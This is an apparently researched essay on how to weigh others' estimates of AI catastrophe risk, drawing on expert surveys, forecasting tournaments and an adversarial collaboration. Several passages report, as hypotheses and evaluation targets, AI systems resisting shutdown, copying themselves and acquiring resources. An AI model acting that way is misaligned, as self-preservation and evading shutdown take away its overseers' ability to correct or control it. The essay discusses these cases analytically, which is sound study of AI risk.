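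Modesty also differs from deference. Rice points out in *Epistemic deference* that a modest person averages the views of many people, while a deferential person can choose one person and ignore the rest. If the newcomer adopts a 90% estimate from the writer who impressed her most, she is being deferential but not modest.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against modesty as a general policy in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). *Epistemic modesty* (2017), a blog post prompted by the book, begins with an ideal case, in which someone meets a person exactly as intelligent, rational and well informed as they are. Yudkowsky's objection concerns experts who work in institutions with bad incentives. Where nobody gains by correcting an error, he argues, an outsider may be able to see that the experts are likely to be wrong.

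Lewis accepts that this happens but asks the outsider, "How are you better?" He distinguishes two ways experts can fail. Sometimes fewer experts have studied the question than one would expect. Public health experts know a great deal about smoking but usually much less about nicotine, so it takes relatively little work to know more about nicotine than most of them. In other cases, many people have studied the question but something has biased them all. The newcomer needs to say which of these applies to the nine people and why it doesn't apply to her. "They are machine learning researchers who have never studied the arguments about catastrophe" would be a good answer, but it isn't true in her case. "They work for AI companies and would rather not believe it" is weaker, because she may have her own reasons for wanting to believe it, such as having made friends with people who do.

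Lewis also doubts that contrarians do well overall. In his judgement, the best ones are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not. This is an impression, since he gives no tally, and a contrarian can matter a lot to p(doom) without being right most of the time. Suppose the consensus is 1%, and a contrarian who gives 60% has a one in five chance of being right. The newcomer's estimate should then be 0.8 × 1% plus 0.2 × 60%, or about 13%. Lewis says that a good contrarian should lower one's confidence in the consensus, and in this example doing so makes the estimate about thirteen times as high.

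The harder problem for modesty is deciding whose consensus to use. In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would probably have said that nobody was about to build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, but the physicists on the Manhattan Project knew better. Lewis concedes that choosing between such groups begins to require the personal judgement about the subject that modesty was supposed to replace. Someone deciding whether to consult machine learning researchers, AI safety researchers or professional forecasters about p(doom) has the same difficulty.

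Critics also ask whether modesty should apply to itself. Most epistemologists don't accept a view as strong as Lewis's, so a modest person should apparently abandon it. Lewis answers that people should be modest about everything except modesty, which he admits is inelegant. He adds that weaker versions have a similar problem, and that the only theories that clearly avoid it are those on which people should ignore disagreement altogether.

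Lewis mentions a compromise that seems to suit the newcomer better than either 60% or 10%. She can work out which questions p(doom) depends on, and defer to others about the probability of each answer. For instance, she might decide that it depends on when advanced AI arrives, whether its goals match what its developers intended, and whether people could correct a failure in time. She can consult different people about each question. If the nine respected people all think that developers would notice a failure in time, she has found the reason for their 10%, and she can ask why they believe it.

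She can also test whether she has noticed something they missed. Lewis suggests that a contrarian and a sceptic bet on whether an expert will change their mind after reading the contrarian's argument, with the loser paying the expert for their time. If one of the nine read her argument and moved from 10% to 40%, she would have a much better reason to trust her 60% than how convincing she finds the argument herself.

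### Deferring in action

People can follow someone's decision without sharing the belief behind it. Suppose the newcomer takes a job at a charity whose director has a p(doom) of 5% and wants to spend most of the budget on other problems. She agreed to carry out the director's plans when she took the job, and she can do so while still believing that the risk is 15%. Large projects would be impossible if everyone had to agree with every decision before acting on it. She should still tell the director that she disagrees, since the director might want to hear why.

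Acting on a colleague's estimate for the sake of a joint project does not make the estimate more accurate. People can easily confuse this with deferring in belief, partly because a manager often does know more than a new employee. A group that agrees to plan for a 30% risk during a two-day workshop may go home believing that the risk is 30%, although nobody gave them a reason to.

The reverse mistake is to infer beliefs from actions. *Dangers of deference* recommends distinguishing between believing what people say and deferring to beliefs that one attributes to them because of what they do. Dario Amodei runs a company that builds advanced AI, yet he puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 25%. A newcomer who looked only at his work might wrongly infer that he thinks the technology is safe.

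Researchers can also reasonably pursue a view that differs from the one they hold after deferring. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks that economists should look for the truth independently of the consensus, but that an economist who became dictator should implement the consensus policy instead of their own. If all researchers deferred when choosing what to study, nobody would discover that the consensus was wrong. The newcomer could reasonably spend a year developing an argument for a 60% risk while using her 15% to decide how much of her savings to give away. Lewis would have her report the 60% when she publishes her argument, because other people can combine it with their own estimates without counting the nine people's opinions again.

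She may also decide that the question isn't worth a year of her time. *Tools for deferring gracefully* advises people to take seriously how much work it is to investigate for themselves, since truly doubting something important is often very hard. It also advises them simply to say that they might be deferring. If no plausible answer would change what she does, a rough borrowed figure is good enough.

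### A checklist for p(doom)

Someone who is thinking of adopting another person's p(doom) can ask four questions.

1. Does the figure refer to the event that the listener has in mind, over the same period and with the same assumptions? If it doesn't, the speaker's expertise is about a different question.
2. Does the speaker have more evidence, or judge the evidence better? An engineer who has seen unpublished test results may deserve deference about what a system can do, but not about how governments will react.
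3. How does the listener know this? "Her answer sounds right to me" is not a reason to defer, because it relies on the listener's own opinion. If there is no better reason, the listener should at most move towards the estimate.
4. How much of the evidence behind the estimate has the listener already counted? An estimate from someone who relied on the same reports as the last three speakers should change the listener's mind much less than one from someone who had studied something different.

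## What do surveys of experts find, and can a reader adopt the average?

A newcomer who wants to average the experts' views, as a modest person would, can use existing surveys. In the largest surveys of AI researchers, the median probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment is 5% to 10%. But individual answers range from 0% to 100%, and the mean is about two or three times the median. A survey can show her how divided researchers are and whether their views are changing, but it gives her much less reason to adopt any one number.

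### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, which was everyone whose contact details it could find. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that people who worry about AI would have no special reason to take part. The project also paid respondents, usually $50, and sent many reminders.

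AI Impacts divided three versions of its extinction question among the survey's respondents. About half saw the first, which asked about AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts also asked everyone how likely advanced AI was to have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. The median answer was 10% on the version about losing control of AI, and 5% on the other two versions and the question everyone was asked.

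| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median for extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2023 | 2,778 | about 15% | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | about 10% | 10% |

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the December 2024 results, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026. According to a Czech news article, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, 1,489 people answered the question about extinction or disempowerment. Their mean answer was 18%, compared with the median of 10% and the quartiles of 1% and 25% that Hanania reported.

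The median could have doubled between 2023 and 2024 without researchers becoming twice as worried, because people answer in round numbers. A median can stay at 5% until half of the answers are 10% or higher, and then jump to 10%. This had already happened in 2023 on the question about losing control, where 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% on the first wording in 2023 to 18% in 2024. A smaller share of researchers also replied in 2024, and they may have differed from those who replied the year before.

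### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters in repeated waves. Superforecasters are generalists who have been unusually accurate on questions whose answers are now known. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked participants how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

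The Institute asked for separate estimates under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

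The Institute describes the difference between the scenarios as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

LEAP's 10% in the bottom row and the 10% from AI Impacts refer to different events, so one does not confirm the other. A war fought with AI weapons that killed a billion people would count for LEAP even if humanity fully recovered. A permanent AI takeover that killed no one would count only for AI Impacts. LEAP's 10% also assumes rapid progress, which the AI Impacts question does not.

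The Institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for this catastrophe, but it gives all three groups' medians for a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. But in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was about an eighth of the AI experts'.

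LEAP also asked about a catastrophe of the larger size from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put this at 15% by 2100. The Institute then calculated what share of the total risk each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about two-thirds under rapid progress and 30% under slow progress. Some forecasters gave a high share because they thought AI would be involved in almost every route to catastrophe. Others treated the main alternatives to AI as separate risks. Two people could therefore expect the same pandemic, in which AI helped someone design the virus, and disagree about whether to count it as an AI risk.

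To combine LEAP's two estimates into one overall probability, a reader needs to know how likely each scenario is. The panel's first report seemed to provide this. According to the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it found that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario by 2030.

But the Institute had asked its experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality. The average prediction was 23%, which the report presented as the probability of the scenario. After criticism, the Institute changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. An update to *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, thanks the pseudonymous blogger titotal, who seems to have played an important part in getting the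 error fixed.

The two wordings can describe different beliefs. Suppose one expert is certain that AI in 2030 will fall between the scenarios and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. She answers 23%, although she sees no chance that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. He also answers 23%, but only his answer is a probability of rapid progress.

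A reader who missed the correction might take 23% of the 10% risk under rapid progress, add 77% of the 2% risk under slow progress, and get 3.8% for the century. No expert gave that figure, though it looks like an expert estimate. The calculation treats a predicted share of votes as a probability and assumes that any progress short of rapid is slow.

### Three averages of the same answers

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that 1,321 people answered the first version of the AI Impacts question in 2023, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The two differ because a few high answers raise the mean but barely affect the median. Suppose nine researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 25% and 80%. The middle answer is 5%, but the mean is 16%, and the 80% answer makes up more than half of the total. If the researcher who gave it lowers her estimate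 to 35%, the mean falls to 11% and the median doesn't change.

A reader can't learn much from either average about what the least worried researchers think. If the four lowest answers were all one in a million, the median would still be 5% and the mean would still round to 16%. This matters because a researcher who answers 2% might support spending a lot of money to reduce the risk, while one who answers one in a million probably wouldn't.

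An analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum plotted the individual forecasts from the 2022 tournament on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. On an ordinary scale, about half of the 88 superforecasters had seemed to agree because their answers clustered near 0%. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty.

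The geometric mean of the odds doesn't solve the problem here, because one researcher in the example said 0%, which makes it 0% whatever the other eight think. The newcomer could defend 0%, 5% or 16% as the average of the same nine answers. To choose between them, she has to decide what the disagreement means. For example, the mean of 16% is hard to justify if she thinks people at the extremes are probably careless or have misread the question.

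An average is also even harder to update than one person's figure, because the nine researchers may each have had a different reason for their answer. If a company built AGI tomorrow, a newcomer who had adopted the median would have no way to work out how to revise it.

### Wording and quick answers

In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, and others how likely it was to cause one because people couldn't control it. The median answers were 5% and 10%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar beliefs. Rounding exaggerates the gap between the medians, but the result still suggests that describing a cause makes a catastrophe easier to imagine, and that some people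 then give it a higher probability.

Forecasts of when AI will arrive are even more sensitive to wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, respondents who were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047. When others were asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116, which is 69 years later, although the two events sound almost the same. The format of the tasks question also mattered: the 50% date was 34 years away when respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, but 17 years away when they gave years for fixed probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists these framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys.

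The largest effect comes from a test on members of the public. The researchers gave some people examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to state the probability of human extinction from any cause as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. Perhaps an AI researcher who writes 5% would also give a tiny probability if the survey made such numbers easier to think of.

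Grace doubts this. She argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that a researcher who means one in a million but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see where 5% would come from. Many of her respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which are unlikely to be attempts to write a tiny fraction. She allows that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for much smaller numbers, but correcting them would hardly affect the median or the mean. Her argument is convincing about the median, but it also means that the survey can't show how small the risk is according to the respondents who think it is small.

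Newspapers have made the wording problem worse. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites headlines from January 2024 that reported a 5% chance that AI could "wipe out humanity". The question had also covered severe disempowerment, and some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind. Grace concedes that literal extinction may account for a small part of the 5%.

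Respondents may not have a settled opinion, however well a question is worded. The survey takes about 15 minutes, and only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. AI Impacts separately analyzed people who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", which could mean they couldn't remember ever thinking about it. Their median was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

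This result shows, as AI Impacts argues, that the 5% didn't come from a few worried enthusiasts. But it also gives readers less reason to defer to the 5%. If people who have hardly considered the question give the same median as everyone else, the figure may depend little on their expertise. A newcomer who has read about AI risk for three months has probably thought about it more than many of these respondents have. On the other hand, respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities, so there is no sign that researchers abandon the 5% once they reflect on it.

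### Who replies

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take part, and those who were worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. Part of this concern is easy to answer. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit over a question about extinction. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped that question was less worried than everyone who answered it, the median would still have been 5%.

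The same calculation can't rule out bias among the people who never started, because there are so many of them that they could have almost any median. AI Impacts has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the 5% median among people who had barely thought about the subject. It also compared groups by how likely they were to reply. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers contacted. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to reply, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate would have made respondents look less worried than the field as a whole.

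This is good evidence that self-selection didn't raise the median from nearly zero to 5%. It doesn't rule out smaller distortions, and the 2024 survey had a lower response rate.

Groups that select themselves can give very different answers. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a slightly modified version of the AI Impacts question, with a mean of 50.5% and a median in the 40% to 60% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap with the AI Impacts survey partly to who attended, but also to the changed wording and to more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. Attendees of the 2026 meeting on existential risk answered a similar question, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

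Surveying every author at the main AI conferences avoids selecting people for their interest in catastrophe, but it still reaches only people who chose to work on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Someone who decided in 2015 that AI would probably kill everyone may have gone into another profession and so never been invited to take the survey.

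### Field's two camps

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning, who rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and their familiarity with technical concepts. About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

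Field describes two camps. People in one see AI as a controllable tool and tend to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. However, Field infers the camps from correlations between answers, and the same correlations would appear if people were spread evenly along a line from unworried to worried. Many respondents also gave answers that fit neither camp neatly. In the sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that those risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

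The least worried respondents were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. One of these ideas is instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (21% said they knew it well or fairly well, which the paper's abstract misreports as the share who had heard of it.) Another of these ideas is scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew this concept, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

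Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. A researcher who assumes that people can switch off a dangerous system may not have heard the argument that the system would try to stop them. If Field is right, the newcomer should give less weight to unworried researchers who have never studied AI risk.

But the influence could also run the other way. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety than people who think the danger is science fiction. Similarly, an atheist may never have heard of transubstantiation, but that isn't why he is an atheist. If people who know the AI safety concepts learned them partly because they were already worried, their estimates shouldn't sway a newcomer much.

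Field's data don't show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field also gave each participant a randomly chosen short passage, either a warning about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions hardly changed, and the differences between passages were too small to distinguish from chance. This is slight evidence against the idea that people are calm because they know little about the risks, but a five-minute passage teaches much less than studying the field would, and only 87 people reached that part of the survey. A better test would randomly assign sceptical researchers to a long course on AI safety and ask for their probabilities a year later.

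Familiarity with safety concepts is only part of the relevant knowledge. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about empirical machine learning, so someone who deferred only to people who know AI safety well would be favouring one kind of expertise over another.

### What a reader can take from the surveys

Despite these problems, a survey has advantages over a list of famous people's estimates. Respondents who get the same version of a question are all asked in the same words, unlike podcast guests. The sample also includes thousands of researchers whom no journalist has ever asked. The AI Impacts surveys show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, and not only famous ones such as Hinton and Bengio. People used to claim that nobody in the field was worried, which would have been a good reason for everyone else to relax if it were true. Hinton and Bengio couldn't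 have disproved this by themselves, because they might have been exceptions.

The surveys also show that many researchers are both hopeful and worried. In 2023, 68.3% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. A newspaper could truthfully emphasize either finding.

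Repeating a survey can reveal changes that a single average would hide. The date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task became one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The questions were nearly identical, so a change in wording can't explain the shift, although AI Impacts expanded the survey to more conferences. LEAP's repeated waves also include questions whose answers will soon be known. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, and the median forecasts of all three groups were between three and four hours.

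The newcomer can check her own estimate against the range of answers. Of the researchers surveyed in December 2024, at least three-quarters gave a probability of 1% or more, and at least three-quarters gave 25% or less. If her p(doom) is far outside that range, such as 0.01% or 60%, she should be able to say what she knows that they don't. She could fairly answer that most of them have spent very little time on this question, and the surveys partly support that. But this is a reason to discount their estimates, not to believe 60%. If her estimate is already between 1% and 25%, the survey gives her little reason to change it.

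A reader shouldn't count a chatbot's estimate as a further opinion, since it may repeat the views of the researchers surveyed. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The 10% in the title matches the median of the December 2024 survey. Kauk warns that the models' answers aren't independent judgements, since they probably reflect published expert polls and other training data, as well as developers' choices in training the models to behave well.

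## Can expertise or a track record show whose estimate to trust?

Expertise and a good forecasting record are reasons to listen to someone, but neither has yet shown whose p(doom) to trust. One reason is a problem the philosopher Adam Elga described in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007).

Elga begins with an easy case in which two friends with equally good eyesight watch a horse race from equally good seats and disagree about which horse won. Before the race, each would have said that if they disagreed, they were equally likely to be right. So each should now be 50% confident that her own answer is right. Neither can call the other the worse judge for picking the wrong horse, because which horse won is what they disagree about.

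His harder case is about Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. To decide how much weight to give Beth's opinion, Ann would like to know how good Beth's moral judgement is. But they also disagree about many related questions, such as whether people have souls, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about nearly all of them, so she doesn't regard Beth as a peer. If Ann set aside every question they disagree about, she would have too little left to judge Beth by.

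Disagreement about p(doom) is more like disagreement about abortion than about the horse race. Suppose a newcomer wants to know whether LeCun or Yampolskiy is the better judge of the risk. She could ask which of them is right about whether language models can lead to AGI, whether advanced systems will resist being switched off, and how far anyone should trust arguments about machines that don't exist yet. But her answers largely determine her own p(doom), so she would be choosing the expert who agrees with her, and without answers she would have no basis for choosing.

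This lets each camp keep thinking the other is unreliable, and members of a cult could defend themselves in the same way. A test of reliability that both camps accept would help.

### Who becomes an expert

Years of study are an imperfect test of whose estimate to trust, because people's views on AI risk can affect whether they choose to study it. Suppose 1,000 students read an introduction to AI risk and 100 of them decide that a catastrophe is likely. Half of those 100 specialise in AI safety, and so do 9 of the other 900. Of the 59 specialists, 50 (or 85%) thought a catastrophe likely before they had done any research. A survey would find that a large majority of the specialists thought so even if their research had taught them nothing about the size of the risk.

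The specialists could still be right. Most people who study homeopathy for a living believe that it works, and people who study the Black Death all believe that it happened. Few doubters join either profession, so an outsider can't use agreement within a profession to judge whether its shared belief is true.

Money and reputation also affect what people say. An employee of an AI company may own shares that would lose value if governments restricted its products, which is a motive to give a low figure. But a high figure advertises how powerful the products are. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book about prediction, raises this possibility in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) and wonders whether everyone believes what they say. Campaigners need donors who think the danger is large, as Tyler complained in 2010. Among sceptics,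 someone who has mocked the idea of AI catastrophe for ten years would be embarrassed to change their mind, and a researcher on biased software may resent the attention that extinction gets.

The same job can give a person reasons both to exaggerate the risk and to understate it, so knowing who pays them seldom shows which way to adjust their estimate. Motives are more informative when someone speaks against their own interests. A researcher who gives up valuable shares to warn people is probably sincere, though she may still be mistaken. Véliz mentions that people differ in their appetite for risk. That could explain why two people who both say 10% make different choices about building AI, but it gives neither of them a reason to state a different number.

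### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters seem to offer a way around these problems, because they earned the title by forecasting well on questions whose answers nobody disputes. From June to October 2022, 89 of them and 80 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. (Hadshar, summarising the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, swaps these two numbers.) The experts specialised in various risks, and only some worked on AI.

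The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage, the organisers combined the two kinds of team. In the last, each team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout, and the organisers gave prizes for persuasive written reasons.

Nobody can yet check forecasts about 2100, so for the distant questions the organisers paid people for accurately predicting what other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. A forecaster who expects the others to think carefully should do well by thinking carefully too. But the method might also reward someone who is merely good at guessing conventional opinion.

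The median estimates for 2100 were:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of discussion did little to bring the groups together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Some participants blame the format. One recalls in the comments that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another says they have never had a conversation in a comment thread that changed anyone's mind, and wished there had been calls.

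The groups also differed in more than forecasting skill. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people regard AI as a leading threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and a commenter suggests that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. If so, part of the gap between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% comes from which experts were willing to spend a summer debating these risks.

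Participants who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about nuclear war and engineered diseases. Knowing a lot about machine learning doesn't explain why someone would worry more about engineered diseases. A person's p(doom) may therefore depend partly on a general feeling about how fragile civilisation is, and anyone who defers to the number would adopt that feeling too.

Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, although she also says the estimates vary so much because "we are clueless". The superforecasters have a better record than most people, but they earned it on questions that resolved within about two years. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters, doubted that much longer forecasts would be useful. Over a year or two, forecasters usually do well to assume that the world will stay much as it is. The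 two camps disagree about whether that is a good assumption about advanced AI.

Choosing forecasters by their record doesn't produce a single estimate. The Irish Times reports that nine expert forecasters in 2023 put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. The superforecasters gave 2.13% to a less severe disaster, but only by 2100. A commenter on the Institute's announcement noticed that several of the forecasters who did best in one annual contest were more worried about AI than the average superforecaster. The commenter, who was also worried, admitted that the sample was small and that this might be confirmation bias.

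### How accurate were they?

In September 2025 the Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored the forecasts that could by then be checked. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. On four questions about AI, covering three standard tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

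Participants' accuracy on these questions had no clear relationship with how worried they were about long-run existential risk. So the newcomer can't choose a p(doom) by copying the most accurate participants, who disagree about it as much as everyone else.

The four AI questions give less reason to favour the experts than they might seem to. A person who expects slow progress on one test will expect it on the others, so the results are closer to one surprise than to four. The questions also concern what AI can do, and someone can be right about that and wrong about whether it will kill us. When superforecasters were asked to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI, but only to about 1%. Being wrong about the speed of progress explains some of the gap between their estimates and the experts', but apparently not all of it.

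Top forecasters may also keep underestimating AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they have done so every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and the post counts this as another failure. Some experts reply that forecasters should expect a few bad misses, and that several years of misses in one field may amount to a single piece of bad luck. Others suspect that the method that made these people superforecasters, starting from how often something has happened before and adjusting slightly, works badly for AI.

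Small probabilities are hard to check even with a good method. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 0.38% chance, and another gives each a 3% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 68% if the first forecaster is right and 5% if the second is. If none happened, that would be strong evidence for the first forecaster, by a factor of 14, but nobody has a record of forecasting 100 unrelated disasters. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", so the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

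### Eight weeks of argument

The tournament divided people's attention among dozens of questions. In April and May 2023, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had a smaller group concentrate on AI. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design and carry out an investigation together. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, and 11 concerned people. The concerned people were all experts whom staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and other effective altruists had recommended.

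The participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. Most of the cruxes would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, though the concerned group had presumably read much of the material before.

At the start, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.10% among the sceptics and 25% among the concerned. Eight weeks later, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants attributed their changes to something other than the arguments. The organisers had also chosen people whose estimates were far apart, and a group chosen for its high estimates will often give slightly lower ones when asked again, whatever happens in between.

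Rosenberg and colleagues think misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a commenter found that the concerned group began its own summary with the point that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely, and that the sceptics left this point out when they summarised the concerned group's arguments.

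One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought this about 1% likely, and said it would raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A negative result would lower their estimate only to about 0.09%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their likelihood, must average 0.1%. They therefore expected the answer to change their estimate very little. A negative result would reassure the concerned group, because years would have passed without the abilities they fear.

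Even the top crux was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that some of this is inevitable, since two groups who agreed that a single question would settle the matter would already disagree less. But both groups could still see the same events through 2030 and continue to disagree widely.

The two groups agreed about more than their estimates suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. They also gave similar probabilities, 30% and 40%, to AI doing severe harm within the next thousand years, which included large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. They differed mainly over timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the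 sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everybody, and how well society would respond.

These disagreements came from different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continent. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with several steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

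Elga's argument would lead one to expect this. Each group thinks the other reasons badly about the kind of question at issue, and neither can show this without assuming its own view of how to reason. In the comments, one reader suggests that the concerned rely on long arguments because anyone predicting a break with the past has to argue for it, while a sceptic can just point to the past. Another thinks this is probably right but replies that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that failing to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument isn't good enough. The second reader adds that the concerned have more to lose by changing their minds, since if they are right they may be among the most important people in history. All this is a good reason to distrust a p(doom) of 90%, but a weaker reason to accept 0.12%, because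 someone can doubt an argument and still give it more than one chance in a thousand of being right.

Karger doubts that more time would have led the participants to agree. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have been enough.

### Yudkowsky's past predictions

A listener can also examine one person's record. In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone and that people could hope for little more than to die with dignity. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, accepted that there were obvious reasons to give this view weight, since Yudkowsky had probably thought about the subject longer than anyone else and had developed many of the original arguments. Garfinkel weighed these reasons against a list of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions, which he openly called cherry-picked.

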